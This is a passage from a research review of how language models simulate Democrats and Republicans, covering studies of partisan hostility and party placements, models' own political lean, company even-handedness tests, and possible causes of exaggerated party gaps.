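The results for meta-perception, or what partisans think the other party feels about them, are erratic. With Qwen2.5, the Republican gap was 0.73 when the short description used "I am" sentences and 4.50 when the same facts were written as questions and answers. Llama 3.1 got the direction wrong with all three short formats, as its simulated partisans expected the other party to feel more kindly towards them than it did. The life stories at least gave the right direction for every model.

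The 2018 survey allows a more direct test of whether simulated partisans give an outsider's view, because it recorded both how Democrats feel about Republicans and how Republicans think Democrats feel about them. Researchers could check which of the two a simulated Democrat's answer is closer to. Kang and colleagues' published distances compare simulated answers only with real people's answers to the same question. These distances show that the life stories help, but not that the stories replace an outsider's view with an insider's.

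GPT-4o matched people less well than its gaps suggest. Its hostility gaps were fairly close to the human ones, but its answers varied only about half as much. Cohen's d, which divides a gap by the spread of the answers, was therefore 3.6 and 3.8 for GPT-4o, compared with 2.2 and 2.3 for people. On subversion it was 3.6 and 4.6, compared with 1.9 and 2.0. GPT-4o's simulated partisans agreed far too much with others in their own party, as simulated partisans also do about policy. GPT-4o was the only chat model and the only one to use expert notes, so either difference could be the cause.

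The life stories are more detailed than the short descriptions and also contain more political information. One of the ten questions is about the person's political views and another is about race. In one published example, a Democrat supports same-sex marriage and legal marijuana but wants smaller government and lower taxes. These views give a model much more information than the word "Democrat" does. Longer stories, a larger pool of stories and the consistency check each improved the match with people in separate tests with Mistral Small.

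### The 87% improvement

Kang and colleagues report an improvement of up to 87%, measured as a reduction in Wasserstein distance. This distance measures how many answers would have to move, and how far, to turn one set of answers into another. Moving 10% of the answers by one option counts the same as moving 5% by two. Unlike the difference between averages, it also detects when a sample has the right average but too little variety.

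The 87% figure is a best-case reduction in distance, not a measure of the personas' accuracy or of how much of the human gap they reproduced. The largest reduction in the published results for partisans is 81%, for Qwen2.5's Democrats on the meta-perception questions, where the distance fell from 0.163 to 0.031. Across the 30 combinations of model, party and survey, the median reduction is about 37% compared with the question-and-answer description.

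That description is a weak baseline. An earlier method, Anthology, gave models a shorter life story written in reply to a single question. Compared with Anthology, the median reduction is about 18%, and the new stories did worse in five of the 30 combinations, all for Republicans.

### Hostility that comes with a party label

Chat models can err in the opposite direction. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* gave personas based on 2020 ANES respondents a questionnaire before letting them interact. With full profiles, every simulated Democrat and Republican running on GPT-4o mini described the other party as hypocritical, selfish and mean. ANES has no comparable questions, so the size of the exaggeration is unknown, but real partisans are very unlikely to be unanimous. Warmth ratings do have a benchmark, and the simulated gap between the two parties was 15 points too wide on a scale from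 0 to 100.

The wording of the profiles caused much of that excess. The profiles used "You hate" for any party or politician the respondent had rated at 10 or below, and "You love" for any rated at 90 or above. Removing these sentences corrected the warmth gap, but the judgements about selfishness and the rest softened only when the researchers also removed the sentence stating the person's party. A model that matches people on one measure of hostility therefore may not match them on another.

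*Persona Setting Pitfall* (Dong, Chin and colleagues, 2024) asked GPT-4o how far it agreed with six Republican and six Democratic statements on issues such as abortion, taxes and marijuana. The model answered on a scale from −3 to +3, first with no identity and then as a member of each party. The paper calls what it measured "outgroup bias", but the measure is narrower than that, because rejecting a statement is a political disagreement and reveals little about what a simulated partisan thinks of the people who accept it.

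| | Republican statements | Democratic statements |
|---|---|---|
| No identity | −1.53 | 2.43 |
| Told to be a Republican | 0.90 | −0.54 |
| Told to be a Democrat | −2.54 | 2.84 |

When simulating a Republican, GPT-4o moved 2.97 points against the Democratic statements and 2.43 towards the Republican ones. When simulating a Democrat, it moved about 1.0 against the Republican statements and 0.41 towards the Democratic ones. Dong and colleagues conclude that the simulated partisans reject the other side at least as strongly as they support their own.

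However, the scale limits how far each score can move. GPT-4o agreed so strongly with the Democratic statements at the start that its score could rise by only another 0.57. As a share of the available room, the Republican identity produced shifts of 54% towards its own side and 55% against the other, while the Democratic identity produced 72% and 69%. Measured this way, the personas no longer appear to reject the other side more strongly than they support their own. The prompts also told the model what to believe about government services, and the effects were much smaller when the prompts contained only a party label or only the description of those beliefs. *I Am Not Them* (Dong, Zhunis and colleagues, 2024) reported the same general pattern for older models, mostly with cultural values. Neither study compared the personas with real partisans.

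Adopting a political persona can also affect how a model judges attacks on that persona's side. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) found that left-wing and right-wing personas in two larger models were each more likely than the other to flag hate speech against their own side. In a smaller Llama model, left-wing personas flagged more of everything.

### Giving people and personas a balanced briefing

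All of these tests measure a persona's views at one moment. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) examined whether a persona's hostility changes as a real person's would. Their benchmark is America in One Room, a 2019 event that brought 526 registered voters together for a long weekend. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) found that participants' feelings towards the other side became much less negative.

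The event was a deliberative poll. As *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes the method, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. Stanford News (2021) reported that Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals that had divided them most.

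Wali and Tayyab built a persona for each participant from 13 facts, including party, age, income and state. The models answered each question on a scale from 0 to 10, first with no briefing and then with a balanced policy briefing placed before the question. Each question was a fresh request, so the prompt never included the model's earlier answer. Five of the questions concerned "those people", meaning the opposing party, such as whether they don't know enough or aren't thinking clearly. A positive shift is supposed to mean more hostility.

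| | Average shift | 95% interval | Personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.21 | −0.33 to −0.09 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | 0.41 to 0.59 | 526 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | −1.43 to −1.29 | 526 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | −1.19 to −0.89 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | −1.56 to −1.29 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | −0.01 to 0.05 | 100 |

People became slightly less hostile, while GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile. Personas from Gemini, Claude and Llama also became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much as people did, and DeepSeek's barely changed. GPT-5.1's Democrats, Republicans and independents all became more hostile on average.

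Wali and Tayyab then replaced the policy briefings with Wikipedia articles on subjects such as pasta, gardening and chess. GPT-5.1 and Gemini now both shifted by −0.75. The researchers conclude that political content triggers GPT-5.1's hostility. They call the pattern "self-sycophancy", meaning that a model conforms to its own stereotype of the persona instead of reasoning from the briefing.

The pasta result also weakens the rest of the comparison. An article about pasta gives no reason to think better of the other party, yet it moved the personas much further than a weekend of deliberation appears to have moved people. Some of each model's shift must therefore come from putting any text before the question. Compared with the irrelevant articles, the policy briefings raised GPT-5.1's hostility by 1.25 points and lowered Gemini's by 0.61, which makes GPT-5.1 look worse and Gemini much better.

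*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) found a similar problem with simulated discussions. Models changed position about as much when they could not see one another's arguments as when they could, and restating their starting positions sharply reduced these changes.

### How well the comparison holds up

The averages contain a scoring problem. Four of the five statements are hostile, but the fifth credits the other side with good reasons for its views, so agreement with it is friendly. The published average adds all five shifts together without reversing that one. People moved 1.01 points towards agreeing with it, and the average counts this as increased hostility. Wali and Tayyab published the separate results for people, GPT-5.1 and Gemini, which makes it possible to reverse the fifth statement and recalculate:

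| | Hostility before | Hostility after | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6.43 | 5.82 | −0.62 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.87 | 5.40 | +0.53 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.19 | 4.88 | −1.31 |

The human shift is now about three times as large, and Gemini overshoots it by a factor of about two instead of six and a half. The same correction would presumably shrink the overshoot of Claude and Llama. GPT-5.1 still moves the wrong way, but its personas were less hostile than real people both before and after the briefing, so the upward shift took them closer to where people ended up. GPT-5.1 is more accurate than Gemini on the final survey but less accurate on the change.

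The phrase "those people" is also ambiguous. In a separate request, with a policy briefing above it, the phrase could easily refer to whoever holds the opposing view in the briefing. Its meaning is even less clear for the 200 independents, who have no single opposing party. On whether the other side is thinking clearly, GPT-5.1's Democrats and Republicans both became less hostile, as people did, but the independents' large shift in the opposite direction made the overall figure positive.

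Wali and Tayyab checked this by naming the party and leaving out the independents. GPT-5.1's shift was then +0.24, down from about +0.39 for the same Democrats and Republicans with the vaguer wording. Gemini's shrank from about −1.5 to −0.34. The clearer wording therefore reduced GPT-5.1's error without eliminating it, and removed most of Gemini's overshoot. When the statements named the persona's own party, GPT-5.1 shifted by −1.09 and Gemini by +0.42, so Gemini's personas became more critical of their own party. Wali and Tayyab read Gemini's shift as favouritism towards one's own party, which seems backwards, since higher scores on four of the five statements mean a worse opinion. The human participants weren't asked these versions, so there is no benchmark for them.

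Other tests suggest that party stereotypes are not the main reason for Gemini's large shift on the original questions. Removing the party from its personas reduced the shift from 6.5 to 4.3 times the published human figure, but it was still about −0.9. Swapping the party labels on Democrats' and Republicans' profiles produced shifts between −1.72 and −1.87, compared with −1.49 and −1.59 with the correct labels. Because Gemini's answers softened by nearly a point even without a party, it is probably reacting to the format or to the briefing in general.

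The human participants also spent days with people from the other party as well as reading the briefings. Larry Diamond, one of the organisers, credited the empathy that grew as they got to know one another, according to Stanford News. Wali and Tayyab acknowledge this difference. Without a group that only read the briefings, it is impossible to say how much the text contributed to the human shift. If it contributed nothing, DeepSeek's near-zero result would be the most realistic of the five.

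Adding a simulated group discussion reduced GPT-5.1's shift from +0.50 to +0.17 but nearly tripled Gemini's overshoot. Messages from other personas are a poor substitute for meeting someone, so this test only partly addresses the objection.

Having only five statements about the other party limits the results more than the small samples do. Although Claude, Llama and DeepSeek each had only 100 personas, their intervals are narrow, and a larger sample is unlikely to turn Claude's change of −1.04 into a rise. But more personas can't show how the models would respond to different statements. GPT-5.1's largest rise, 1.28 points, was on the statement about whether the other side knows enough, where people's average hardly changed.

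GPT-5.1's greater hostility after political text is the best supported of these findings, because it has the right control, holds when the party is named, and appears in nearly every demographic group. It fits a stereotype of partisans as people who grow angrier whenever politics comes up. But as Wali and Tayyab say, we cannot tell from answers alone whether the effect comes from a stereotype of the persona or from other associations the model learned in training.

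They also suggest that base models fail in similar ways, citing *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026), which found that ten models did not reproduce how people's political opinions respond to party cues and appeals for accuracy. But that study tested chat models and used "base" to mean models without a persona. It is still unknown whether base models with long life stories would respond to a briefing more as people do.

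Giving a persona the real person's starting opinion may make it more accurate. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, simulated 391 British participants who changed or kept their opinions after reading Reddit comments. When the models received each participant's starting opinion, five of the six showed no systematic error in the direction of the change, although the size of their errors for individuals varied considerably. GPT-5.1's personas, which did not receive the real people's starting opinions, began at 4.47 on whether the other side believes untrue things, while the people they represented began at 7.67.

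## Models' own political lean and whether one party is distorted more

Language models' answers to political questions usually favour the left when the models aren't told to answer as a Democrat or a Republican. This doesn't mean that they also caricature Republicans, because a model can have a political lean without exaggerating a party's views, and vice versa.

Suppose Democrats average 3.5 on the seven-point ideology scale and Republicans average 5.1. Two imaginary models might answer like this:

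| | Model's own answer | Where it puts Democrats | Where it puts Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans left, describes both parties correctly | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Has no lean, exaggerates both parties | 4.3 | 2.5 | 6.1 |

The second model would show no political lean on any test of its own opinions, although it places the parties more than twice as far apart as they really are.

A lean could still affect placements, for instance by making a model push one party further out than the other. To look for this, it helps to split the errors into a stretch and a shift:

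stretch = (error for Democrats + error for Republicans) ÷ 2

left shift = (error for Democrats − error for Republicans) ÷ 2

An error is positive when the model places a party too far from the center. The stretch is how far the model moves each party away from the other, and the shift is how far it moves both parties to the left. A model that put Democrats at 2.0 and Republicans at 5.6 would have errors of 1.5 and 0.5, so its stretch would be 1.0 and its left shift 0.5.

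When Sun and colleagues simulated Democrats and Republicans with GPT-3.5, both groups were too liberal on admitting refugees by almost the same amount.

### Models as voters, legislators and judges

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) measured the political lean of 43 models by asking them questions that real voters and officials had already answered. They told each model to pretend to be a voter, a member of the House of Representatives or a Supreme Court justice, but did not assign it a party. They then placed models and people on shared scales, based on who tended to give the same answers.

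| Role | Questions | People for comparison | Where the models fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter | 46 policy questions from a national election survey | 60,000 voters | All on the Democratic side, some beyond the average strong Democrat |
| House member | 1,221 floor votes since 2007 | 1,327 members of Congress | Spread across the space between the parties |
| Justice | 1,749 cases from 2006 to 2026 | 16 justices | All to the left of John Roberts, some beyond Ketanji Brown Jackson |

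The most conservative models in the voter test, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet, were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

The models' ideological ranking changes from one role to another. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models as a legislator and among the closest to the centre as a justice, but among the most liberal as a voter. Phi 3.5 MoE was one of the most liberal legislators and one of the most conservative voters. A single test therefore cannot establish how far left a model is in general, and Aldahoul and colleagues describe their results as positions a model expresses in a particular role.

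The role-play doesn't seem to produce the lean. When the researchers removed the instruction to pretend, the models' answers to the voter questions still agreed well with the originals (kappa of about 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). Several models refused to take positions when the prompt asked them to answer "as an LLM". Three base models were mostly near the centre, so much of the lean probably comes from chat training.

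The lean also varies by issue. On a scale where 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 is the average strong Republican, the median voter is at about 0.30. Roughly half of the models' positions on individual issues were below 0, and about 3% were above 1. The models were furthest left on issues such as healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare. On gun control, immigration and taxes, most were between 0 and 1. Mistral Large was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing.

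In the researchers' own figures, the models look more like strong partisans, although the researchers compare this mixture to the opinions of moderate voters, who often hold strong views that offset one another. They scored each liberal answer as −1 and each conservative answer as +1, then calculated the variance, which is highest when the answers are evenly split. The median voter scored 0.79, strong partisans averaged 0.61 and models averaged 0.60. Someone who gave the liberal answer to about 82% of the questions would score 0.60. With only two possible answers, the variance depends entirely on how lopsided they are, so it is mostly another measure of the lean.

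The study describes the models as very liberal on a second dimension of congressional voting, which political scientists associate with civil rights. This claim is hard to use because the study also calls the upper end of that dimension conservative and places most models above the Republicans, which would make those models more conservative than the Republicans.

### Slant as readers see it

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two coauthors had people judge fuller replies, because few people ask a chatbot to choose between "support" and "oppose". According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, 10,007 Americans made 180,126 judgements comparing replies from 24 models to prompts on 30 political topics. The participants, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. They saw one widely used model as leaning left on 24 of the 30 topics.

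These judgements measure how slanted a reply seems, not how accurate it is. A reply can seem slanted because it states a fact that embarrasses one party, or seem balanced while being wrong about both. But Democrats also saw the slant, so the result doesn't come only from conservatives who dislike what they read. KTRH's *AI Has An Opinion And It Usually Leans Left* (2026) reports that a smaller test by the Washington Post pointed the same way, with leading models consistently favouring left-leaning arguments on contested questions.

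Grok is an exception when models are asked whom to vote for. In October 2026 the research studio Convovo asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Local opinion made little difference to GPT's picks. It chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, while Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

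Web searches may have contributed to the split. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the consumer apps refused to answer, but that Convovo's head, Tapan Parikh, then got largely matching recommendations from them with simple prompts.

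A forced choice cannot show how strong a lean is. A model that slightly preferred the Democrat in every race would give the same answers as one that strongly preferred the Democrat.

### A questionnaire and 48 real votes

A model's lean on a questionnaire may not appear in its practical decisions. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models the 75-question policy questionnaire from Smartvote, a Swiss service that matches voters with candidates. Compared with 184 members of the National Council, the models formed a tight cluster left of the centre of parliament.

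Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 proposals from federal referendums held between 2021 and 2026, and told them to vote yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost every time, so the analysis covers the other eight.

For each model, Barmettler calculated the correlation between how far right a party stands and how much the model agreed with it. On the questionnaire the average correlation was −0.77, so the models generally agreed less with parties further to the right. On the referendums, most models agreed most with centrist or centre-right parties. The average correlation there was +0.34, but none of the eight correlations was clearly different from zero. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which side it favoured in the referendums, although eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

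Barmettler concludes that models facing real decisions behave more like cautious civil servants than like allies of the left. Two of the models, Grok and Mistral, were certainly cautious, voting no on 45 and 40 of the 48 proposals respectively. Each rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates.

Memorization could also explain the centrist result. The prompts included each referendum's title and date, and GPT-5.4 matched the actual outcome on 47 of the 48. A model that repeated memorized outcomes would tend to agree with centrist parties, which are probably on the winning side more often than the left or the right. The answer format may also have affected the result, since the questionnaire allowed "rather yes" and "rather no" and the referendums did not. The study is good evidence that the measured lean depends on the test, but it doesn't establish that the lean disappears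 on real decisions.

### How the companies test for even-handedness

OpenAI and Anthropic test whether their models treat the two sides alike in conversation. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, which run from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, grades the replies for five faults:

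- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing a political question without a good reason

OpenAI's evaluation of political bias scores models from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias. The worst-case scores of two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, were 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative prompts did. The evaluation focused on American English and excluded web search.

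OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in normal use show signs of political bias. Most replies in normal use have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political replies could be much higher. If one reply in a hundred were political, for example, nearly 1% of political replies could be biased. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) still referred readers to this evaluation and gave no newer scores.

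Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as one request for an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and another for an essay defending the Republican alternative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies in each pair were similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. It also graded how often models acknowledged opposing views and how often they refused.

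| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Claude ran with Anthropic's standing instructions, which tell it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no such instructions.

Later Claude models scored about the same. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6, and mentions a broader outside review that was still in progress. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 was substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, also includes the test.

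Both companies use models as graders. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 92% of the even-handedness grades, compared with the 85% agreement Anthropic saw with human graders in a similar test. But models can agree with each other and miss what people notice. Hall and his coauthors found that models were poor at judging whether a person would see another model's reply as biased. The graders disagreed most about Llama 4, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful but never did what the user had asked.

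Anthropic's test uses one short prompt at a time, without earlier conversations. A small preliminary audit suggests that earlier conversations can affect a model's answers. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans asked election questions in their own ChatGPT accounts, with the memory feature on and off. With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, a very small shift.

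A model could get a perfect score on either company's test and still describe the parties inaccurately. For example, it could write equally detailed and persuasive essays for the two parties, each defending a position more extreme than most of that party's supporters hold. Anthropic says that Claude should be able to describe each side's views in ways that side would recognise. Checking this would require Democrats and Republicans to read descriptions of their own views, but a model assigns Anthropic's main score.

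### Which party GPT-4 places less accurately

In the ANES experiment by Jeoung and colleagues, GPT-4 made larger errors about Democrats than about Republicans. A left-leaning model that behaved like a human Democrat would make larger errors about Republicans, because human partisans exaggerate the other party's positions much more than their own party's.

GPT-4's main error in both sets of results is to push both parties outwards. In the main results, its average error was about 1.3 points for Democrats and 0.8 for Republicans, which amounts to an outward stretch of about 1.1 points and a left shift of only about 0.2. When the researchers varied GPT-4's temperature, the average errors were about 1.4 to 1.5 points for Democrats and about 0.5 for Republicans, which amounts to a stretch of about 1.0 and a left shift of about 0.5.

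The shift varies greatly between topics:

| Topic | Error for Democrats | Error for Republicans | Stretch | Left shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid to Black Americans | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Women's role | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Liberal–conservative | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Health insurance | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Defense spending | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.0 | −0.3 |

The stretch is close to one point on all five topics, while the shift ranges from almost a point to the left to a third of a point to the right. A general bias for or against one party would produce a more consistent shift across topics.

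Some of the shift has ordinary explanations. GPT-4 placed Democrats at 2 and Republicans at 6 on both health insurance and ideology, each two points from the middle of the scale. On health insurance, the midpoint between the parties' actual positions is also 4, so the two errors are equal. On ideology, the actual midpoint is about 4.3, so the same answers produce a larger error for Democrats. On women's role, the outdated survey benchmark may account for most of GPT-4's error.

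Survey respondents also misplaced Democrats more than Republicans. Across the seven topics with published placements, they rated Democrats an average of 0.27 points too extreme and Republicans 0.11. Old data can't explain this difference, since respondents were describing the parties of their own time. GPT-4 may have learned the public's misperceptions of the parties, including the larger error about Democrats.

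The larger error for Democrats rules out only one way a lean could affect placements. A left-leaning model might instead attribute its own opinions to Democrats and place them too far left, which would produce a larger error for Democrats, as in GPT-4's results. If so, the error should be largest on the issues where models lean furthest left. Aldahoul and colleagues found that healthcare is one of those issues, but GPT-4's error for Democrats on health insurance is below its average. This is weak evidence against the idea, because the two studies used different questions and mostly different models.

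Other models do not share GPT-4's pattern on every topic. On defense spending, GPT-3.5 placed Republicans 2.0 points too far right and Democrats 0.4 points too far right. Someone who looked only at that question would conclude that models exaggerate how far right Republicans are.

### When the question is about character

The evidence that models treat Republicans worse is much stronger in tests about character than in tests about policy. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Western Politics*, gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral pairs of sentences that were identical except for the party or politician. The models had to choose the more "logically plausible" sentence. On the questions about American parties, they chose Democrats for positive statements 600 times and Republicans 48 times. For negative statements, they chose Republicans 580 times and Democrats 43 times.

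Half of the full question set was adversarial and included extreme accusations, such as "systemic embezzlement". The models were slightly more likely to make a consistent choice on the neutral half, so the hostile wording does not explain the overall result. The researchers, who work for the AI security company Enkrypt AI, conclude that the associations are embedded in the models and do not depend on the prompt.

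The size of the imbalance is much less certain than its direction. Like Convovo's test, this one forced models to choose, so the ratio of 600 to 48 does not mean that they rate Democrats twelve times as highly. The comparison of leaders is harder to interpret because the Republicans included Richard Nixon, who resigned over Watergate. Choosing Nixon in a question about dishonesty may reflect that history more than any view of Republicans in general.

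Some evidence from outside the United States is similar. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) had models vote on thousands of motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. The models were mostly small or old, and they usually came out centre-left or centrist. The study also reports a bias against right-conservative parties in all three countries.

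Word associations offer a less direct test than asking models to choose between parties. In *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025) had models list words associated with a cue, as people do in psychology experiments. They linked the words into a network and simulated how activating one word would activate others. A strong path from a party's name to an unpleasant word would suggest a negative association. Across gender, religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation and party, they found that models matched human biases in some cases and diverged in others. These mixed results give less reason to expect a uniform bias than the near-unanimous forced choices do.

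None of this contradicts GPT-4's placements. A model could place both parties a point too far out on policy and still describe Republicans as less honest. The evidence on policy positions suggests that models exaggerate both parties, though the detailed comparison of errors comes mainly from one older model. Most of the evidence on character suggests that models treat Republicans worse. But honesty has no survey benchmark, so this evidence shows that models describe one party more favourably, not which description is exaggerated.

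Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol would be useful for testing whether lean affects placements, because they consistently chose opposite parties. Researchers could ask both models where they place themselves and the average Democratic and Republican voter, then compare the answers with a current survey. If lean causes the unequal errors, the two models' party placements should differ from the survey results in opposite directions. If they differ in the same direction, a shared cause is more likely, such as similar training text or a tendency to centre the parties on the middle of the scale.

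## Where the exaggeration comes from and what reduces it

Researchers have not traced the exaggeration to a single cause. A model could learn it from text written by politically engaged people, and training the model as a chatbot could add to it. In simulated samples, some of it could also come from the model's tendency to give the single most likely answer. Each explanation has some support, but none fits all the evidence.

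Giving a model real information about the person it imitates is the best-supported remedy. Party placements appeared to improve greatly when Jeoung and colleagues warned models about stereotypes, but much of that improvement may come from asking each question fewer times.

### Training text and chat training

People who follow politics closely presumably write most of the political text on the internet. Westfall and colleagues found that these people also misjudge the parties the most. A model trained to continue their writing could learn the exaggeration from it.

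If so, a base model should exaggerate even before chat training. Jeoung and colleagues tested this on a small scale with the base and chat versions of Llama 2. The table shows how far apart each version placed the parties on the seven-point scales.

| Topic | Party gap | Llama 2 base | Llama 2 chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurance | 1.80 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Liberal–conservative | 1.65 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
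| Government services | 1.55 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Guaranteed jobs | 1.45 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Aid to Black Americans | 1.29 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Defense spending | 1.01 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Urban unrest | 0.65 | −1.5 | 1.35 |
| Rights of the accused | 0.49 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Women's role | 0.27 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The base model's gaps between the parties add up to 1.4 times the real total, and the chat model's add up to 1.9 times. Jeoung and colleagues suggest that chat training may lead a model to exaggerate, but the individual placements give this only weak support. The base model's total is low partly because of its mistakes. It put both parties at 1 on aid to Black Americans, and it put Republicans to the left of Democrats on urban unrest. The chat model was more accurate about Democrats on health insurance, placing them at 3, close to their real average of 3.10, while the base model placed them at 1.

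Averaged over the nine topics, the chat model placed Republicans about 0.9 points further right than the base model did, and Democrats about 0.4 points further right. Chat training therefore seems to have shifted both parties' placements to the right, and the gap between them grew because the Republican placement shifted more.

The base model's averages may also come from only two or three usable answers per question, which would be too little data to show what chat training does. On women's role, for example, the base model put Republicans at 2.0 with a standard deviation of 1.41, which is what one answer of 1 and one answer of 3 would give.

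Newer evidence from Europe suggests that at least some differences in how models handle parties already exist in the base model. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, compared five base models with their chat versions. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. In each of ten languages, they ranked five party families by how well a model predicted their manifestos. The best-predicted family got 4 points and the worst got 0, so equal treatment would give each family an average of 2. With the base models, social democratic parties averaged 3.0 to 3.3 points and nationalist parties 0.4 to 0.7. The chat versions gave nearly the same results. In separate texts from the European Parliament, the parties' perplexities in the base and chat versions correlated at 0.99.

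Lerner and Yvon conclude that this unequal treatment comes from the original training and that later training hardly affects it. But a model can predict a party's manifesto poorly and still place the party accurately. A correlation of 0.99 is also possible even if chat training widened every difference between the parties. Neither study changed the training text, which would be the most direct way to test whether engaged writers are responsible.

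### Giving the likeliest answer

Suppose 60% of Reds and 40% of Blues want to close a library. If a model gives every simulated resident the most likely answer for their party, 100% of Reds and no Blues will want to close it. The gap between the parties grows from 20 points to 100, even though the model's probabilities may match the true shares.

Always giving the most likely answer can also hide a real difference between the parties. If 80% of Reds and 55% of Blues want to close the library, every simulated resident wants to close it and the gap disappears. The practice therefore widens the party gap only on questions where the two parties' most common answers differ, but it reduces the spread of answers within each party on nearly all questions.

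Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) showed in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* that a model can fail to reproduce a distribution even when the prompt states the correct shares. They told a model how often a biased coin lands heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities it assigned to heads and tails were far from those in the prompt. It did much better when it wrote out a sequence of 30 flips or stated the percentages. Earlier work cited in the paper found that models put too much probability on a few survey answers, especially after training on human ratings. Chat training may therefore also contribute to exaggeration in this way.

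Choosing only the most likely answer cannot fully explain the exaggeration in simulated partisans. Bang and colleagues drew answers from Qwen and Gemma in proportion to the models' probabilities, so less likely answers were sometimes chosen, and the party gaps were still too wide. When they sharpened Qwen's probabilities to favour the most likely answers, the gap rose from 1.52 to 1.83 times the human gap on the spending survey, but only from 1.18 to 1.24 times on the GSS. They made these comparisons after adjusting the samples to match the public's overall answers. Gemma's gaps hardly changed, probably because its probabilities already favoured one answer.

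The explanation works less well for direct party placements. Republicans' most common answer on defense spending is 4, but GPT-4 put them at 6 in 19 of 20 runs. Raising GPT-4's temperature, which makes it give less likely answers more often, barely changed its average errors.

### A partisan direction inside a model

Researchers can also look for party differences in a model's internal calculations. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small chat model from Meta. The model processes text in 32 layers, and each layer represents it as a list of 4,096 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results:

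score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆

Here h₁, h₂, … are the model's numbers and w₁, w₂, … are the weights. Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find weights that give Republican tweets high scores and Democratic tweets low ones. Together the weights define a direction in the model's internal space, and a text's score is its position along that direction.

At layer 18 the probe had an AUC of 0.945, meaning that a randomly chosen Republican tweet would score higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one 94.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The AUC was 0.935 on tweets that Tam had held back from training. When Tam asked the model which party a tweet came from, it was right 64.4% of the time. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the model seems to contain more information about party than its answers show.

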